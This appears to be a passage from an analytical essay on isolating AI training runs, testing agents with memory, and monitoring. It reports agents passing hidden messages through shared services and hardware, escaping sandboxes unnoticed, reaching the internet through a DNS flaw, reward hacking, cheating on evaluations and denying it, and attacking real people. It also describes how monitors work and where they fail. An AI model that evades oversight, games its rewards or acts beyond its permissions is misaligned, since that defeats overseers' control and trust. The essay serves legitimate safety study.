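A separate sandbox for each run keeps an agent from finding another agent's files on its own machine. OpenAI already gave each run its own container, an enclosed set of files and programs, before the July attack. Its August plan requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and shares less with the underlying machine than a container does. The plan also adds two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of computers.

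Removing shared services closes message boards like the one in OpenAI's package repository. Under the plan, OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any service these runs can still reach. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the company reduced *standing privileges*, the permissions a program holds even when it doesn't need them.

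Restricting network access keeps agents off boards on public websites, such as the German wiki. By October, OpenAI had removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training and built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages where agents can practice browsing and searching. It also limits communication to authorized agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes network barriers that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. Anthropic began limiting its newer models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its change.

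Clearing leftover files prevents an agent from finding what an earlier one left behind, which is a slower version of the shared board. The developer can keep a copy of the files where agents can't reach it. When OpenAI took the compromised repository offline in July, it preserved the storage, so investigators still had the messages after the agents lost access to them.

Keeping evaluation records out of training data prevents later models from learning from them. OpenAI's plan similarly includes filtering out model-written training data that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behavior. Such a filter could remove an agent's account of how it cheated, but it might miss a tendency passed on through ordinary-looking numbers. Filtering also doesn't undo behavior that reinforcement learning has already rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing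 it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, so the training directly reinforced this behavior.

Hidden messages can't reach a run that never receives another instance's output. But where agents hand work to one another, hidden messages can still pass between them despite all these measures. Researchers have also designed protocols for getting useful work out of models that a developer doesn't trust, and some of these protocols limit what instances can pass to one another.

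### Why separation is hard to establish

Any service that several runs can write to may carry messages between them, whatever its purpose. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example based on behavior it saw in training. An agent writes the answer to question 12 and a request for the answer to question 19 into a web address, then requests that address. A shared index page stores the address, and the next agent reads it there.

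Closing one such service still lets runs communicate through the others. If 1,200 runs can all write to the same ten services, removing nine of the services leaves all 719,400 pairs of runs able to communicate. The developer has to secure every service, which is hard even when each one is probably safe. If 20 services each have an independent 95% chance of being secure, the chance that all 20 are secure is only 36%.

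After the July attack, OpenAI reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had teams of agents look for weaknesses, and they found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", according to the company's statement in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A developer can't simply remove all such services, because assessors need logs to find out what agents did.

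In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the same agents found ways to communicate through the hardware. So even runs that share no files or services may not be fully separate. OpenAI responded partly by adding checks for attempts to collaborate, which detect such communication but don't make it impossible.

Gaps can also arise by accident. On September 20, after the first round of improvements, a model in training exploited an error in the system that translates website names into network addresses, reached the internet, and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and stopping it by hand took more than two hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox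 failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

OpenAI says that in its later tests, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't show that no route exists, and it relies on the monitors working. It also applies only to the agents that searched, since a later model might find something they missed. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models continually try to escape or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

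### What separation costs

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and a hold on the largest planned training run. Keeping runs separate caused only part of this delay, because OpenAI was also extending its monitoring and collecting evidence about how the models behave.

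An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI said in September that isolation is difficult in practice because training needs many kinds of tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting AI data centers from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

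Keeping runs separate also makes agents less useful. A developer that starts every run with empty memory gives up the gains that Xue and colleagues measured. Banning communication would prevent teamwork that the developer has deliberately trained. OpenAI's official tool lets a model and its subagents divide a job and finish it sooner, and it gives assessors one place to read the messages.

OpenAI believes that training with this tool also led models to improvise their own channels, so it has to teach them to collaborate only where they have permission. It plans more training with multiple agents to make each one resist messages from unverified channels.

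Separation can also make tests less realistic. OpenAI says most evaluations don't need the live internet, but an agent that behaves well in a stored copy of the web may behave differently on sites that respond to it. Pages that never change might reveal to the agent that the run is a test.

### Testing with memory switched on

Assessors can instead accept that agents will have memory and test them with it. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, called for sets of tasks that compare models' alignment with and without various forms of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiments with frozen memories show how to do this. Some tasks should fall outside the scope of the stored notes, as Liang and colleagues' results show.

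The number of test runs matters less than the number of different histories behind them. Runs that share a history are correlated, as the runs on the message board were, so *N* runs with *m* per history and a correlation of *ρ* within each history are worth about

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent runs. The table shows three ways to use 3,000 runs, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and histories of 4,000 interactions each, about as long as Al-Tawaha and colleagues' synthetic ones.

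| Histories | Runs per history | Equivalent independent runs | Interactions to build the histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 12 million |
| 100 | 30 | about 190 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 300 | about 20 | 40,000 |

Assessors with few histories could also miss a dangerous memory. If 2% of users have a note that makes the agent reckless, 3,000 randomly chosen histories would include about 60 such notes. A sample of 100 would include about two and have a 13% chance of including none.

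Building a history takes time because each session depends on the notes from earlier ones. At one minute per interaction, 4,000 interactions take almost three days. Assessors can build many histories at once, and after freezing a memory they can test many copies of it at once too. But a new model may write different notes from the same sessions, so assessors might have to repeat the work for every release. Real users' memories would be the most realistic, but they contain private information, so assessors will often have to invent histories, which may leave out unusual cases.

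### DeChant's case for controlling memory

*Episodic memory* is memory of events in which one took part, as distinct from general knowledge. In a paper with no new experiments, DeChant argued that giving agents episodic memory would create four kinds of risk.

One is deception. An agent can deny everything without any memory, but to keep up a more complicated lie it has to track what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, strategically deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a crude form of memory within one task, so this is only indirect evidence about memory between sessions.

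Agents could also retain information that people want them to forget, as when someone uses a household robot to spy on the rest of the family. And they could use memories in ways nobody predicted. In DeChant's example, a robot sees its owner go to a neighbor's apartment to borrow sugar. When someone later asks it to bake cookies, it enters the neighbor's apartment without permission, because it never understood that the owner had asked first. Liang and colleagues later measured the same kind of overgeneralization in coding agents.

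The fourth risk is improved *situational awareness*, an agent's understanding of its own circumstances. DeChant suggests that an agent could learn patterns in the timing or content of safety audits and use them to avoid detection. He also expects agents to learn about their own abilities and limitations by recalling successes and failures, which comes closer to knowledge of a disposition than knowledge about tests does.

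He proposed four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Developers should store memories in a form that users can detach from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their memories after forming them.

Claude Code's text-file notes largely satisfy the first three principles but not the fourth, because the agent maintains them itself. DeChant proposes the fourth because an agent rewarded for the performance it reports from memory might find it easier to change the memory than to perform better. But an agent that can't revise its notes may keep relying on outdated ones. A scaffold could avoid this by letting the agent edit its working notes while it keeps a separate log that the agent can't change.

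DeChant also argued that memories could make agents safer by letting people monitor and explain what an agent did. He thought developers could withhold an agent's memories from it more easily than other information. Deleting facts from a model's weights is unreliable, and an agent with internet access can look up public facts or learn new skills. But information about an agent's own history isn't widely available, so whoever controls the stored memories can decide what the agent learns about its past. For instance, a developer could give an agent its notes about a project but withhold the number of times it edited failing tests.

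This argument is convincing for one agent's private history, as long as the agent can't leave copies elsewhere. It is weaker for dispositions, because all instances of a model share them and assessors publish what they measure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks, or 14.1%, and four other models cheated in 7.8% to 12.6%. An agent that knew which model it ran on and had web access could look up its rate. These results include the total number of runs, which most agents' notes do not.

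### What assessors keep when agents have records

Even if an agent knows its own rates, assessors can restore it to an earlier state and run it again. AISI did this after agents running on Claude Mythos 5 created fake online identities and tried to get malicious code into other people's software. Its researchers gave the model a standardized summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether the attack would be harmful. The model agreed it would be, but carried on when allowed to continue, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. An agent couldn't learn this from its own log, which contains only one continuation from each point.

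OpenAI similarly reran a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

Restoring an agent does not return its surroundings to their earlier state. A website may have changed since the original run, and to repeat one run from the July message board, assessors would need to restore hundreds of other runs. Assessors can also prepare only so many starting points. When AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but the institute cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

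Assessors can also change one detail and keep everything else the same. In the Mythos 5 experiments, AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model justified its attacks by concluding that its targets were simulated. This suggests that the stated belief did not drive the attacks. But changing one factor at a time can miss the effects of combinations. With ten yes-or-no factors, it covers 11 of the 1,024 possible versions of a test. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, so an agent that can tell an assessor has edited its memory may change its behavior for that reason too.

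Reading all the runs together remains useful because an agent's memory usually covers one user or project, while a developer can compare runs across many. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack searched millions of runs. But assessors can count only what they detect, and AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote almost no reasoning for the steps the monitor flagged, and that when asked, less than half the time did they admit to wrongdoing and call it wrong. Reading more runs doesn't correct the undercount. If an agent cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches half of those, the measured rate will settle near 5% however many runs assessors read.

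Detection is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

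In another AISI test, models had to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and the test didn't measure how often models would try to escape unprompted. Still, an assessor who reads every log of actions can no longer assume that the model behaved well in a run that raised no alerts.

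Assessors who decide what an agent stores can partly control the agent as well as learn about it. They can delete a note that causes trouble, or give every agent the same memories to make their behavior easier to predict, as DeChant suggests. But they control only the stores they manage, and in deployment the user often decides what to keep. Assessors would still have to test their choices, because reading a note doesn't reveal how an agent will apply it.

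Finally, assessors with access to the weights can examine a model's activations, which logs of its behavior don't contain. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring starts with *probes*, small detectors for particular patterns in the activations. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and other agents can investigate the full transcript. Probes could become more valuable as models write down less of their reasoning. But a probe finds only the patterns its designers trained it to find, and further training of the model may change how it represents them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

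Outside assessors may not have this option. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that several frontier companies have voluntarily given some outside organizations access before release. That access doesn't necessarily include the weights.
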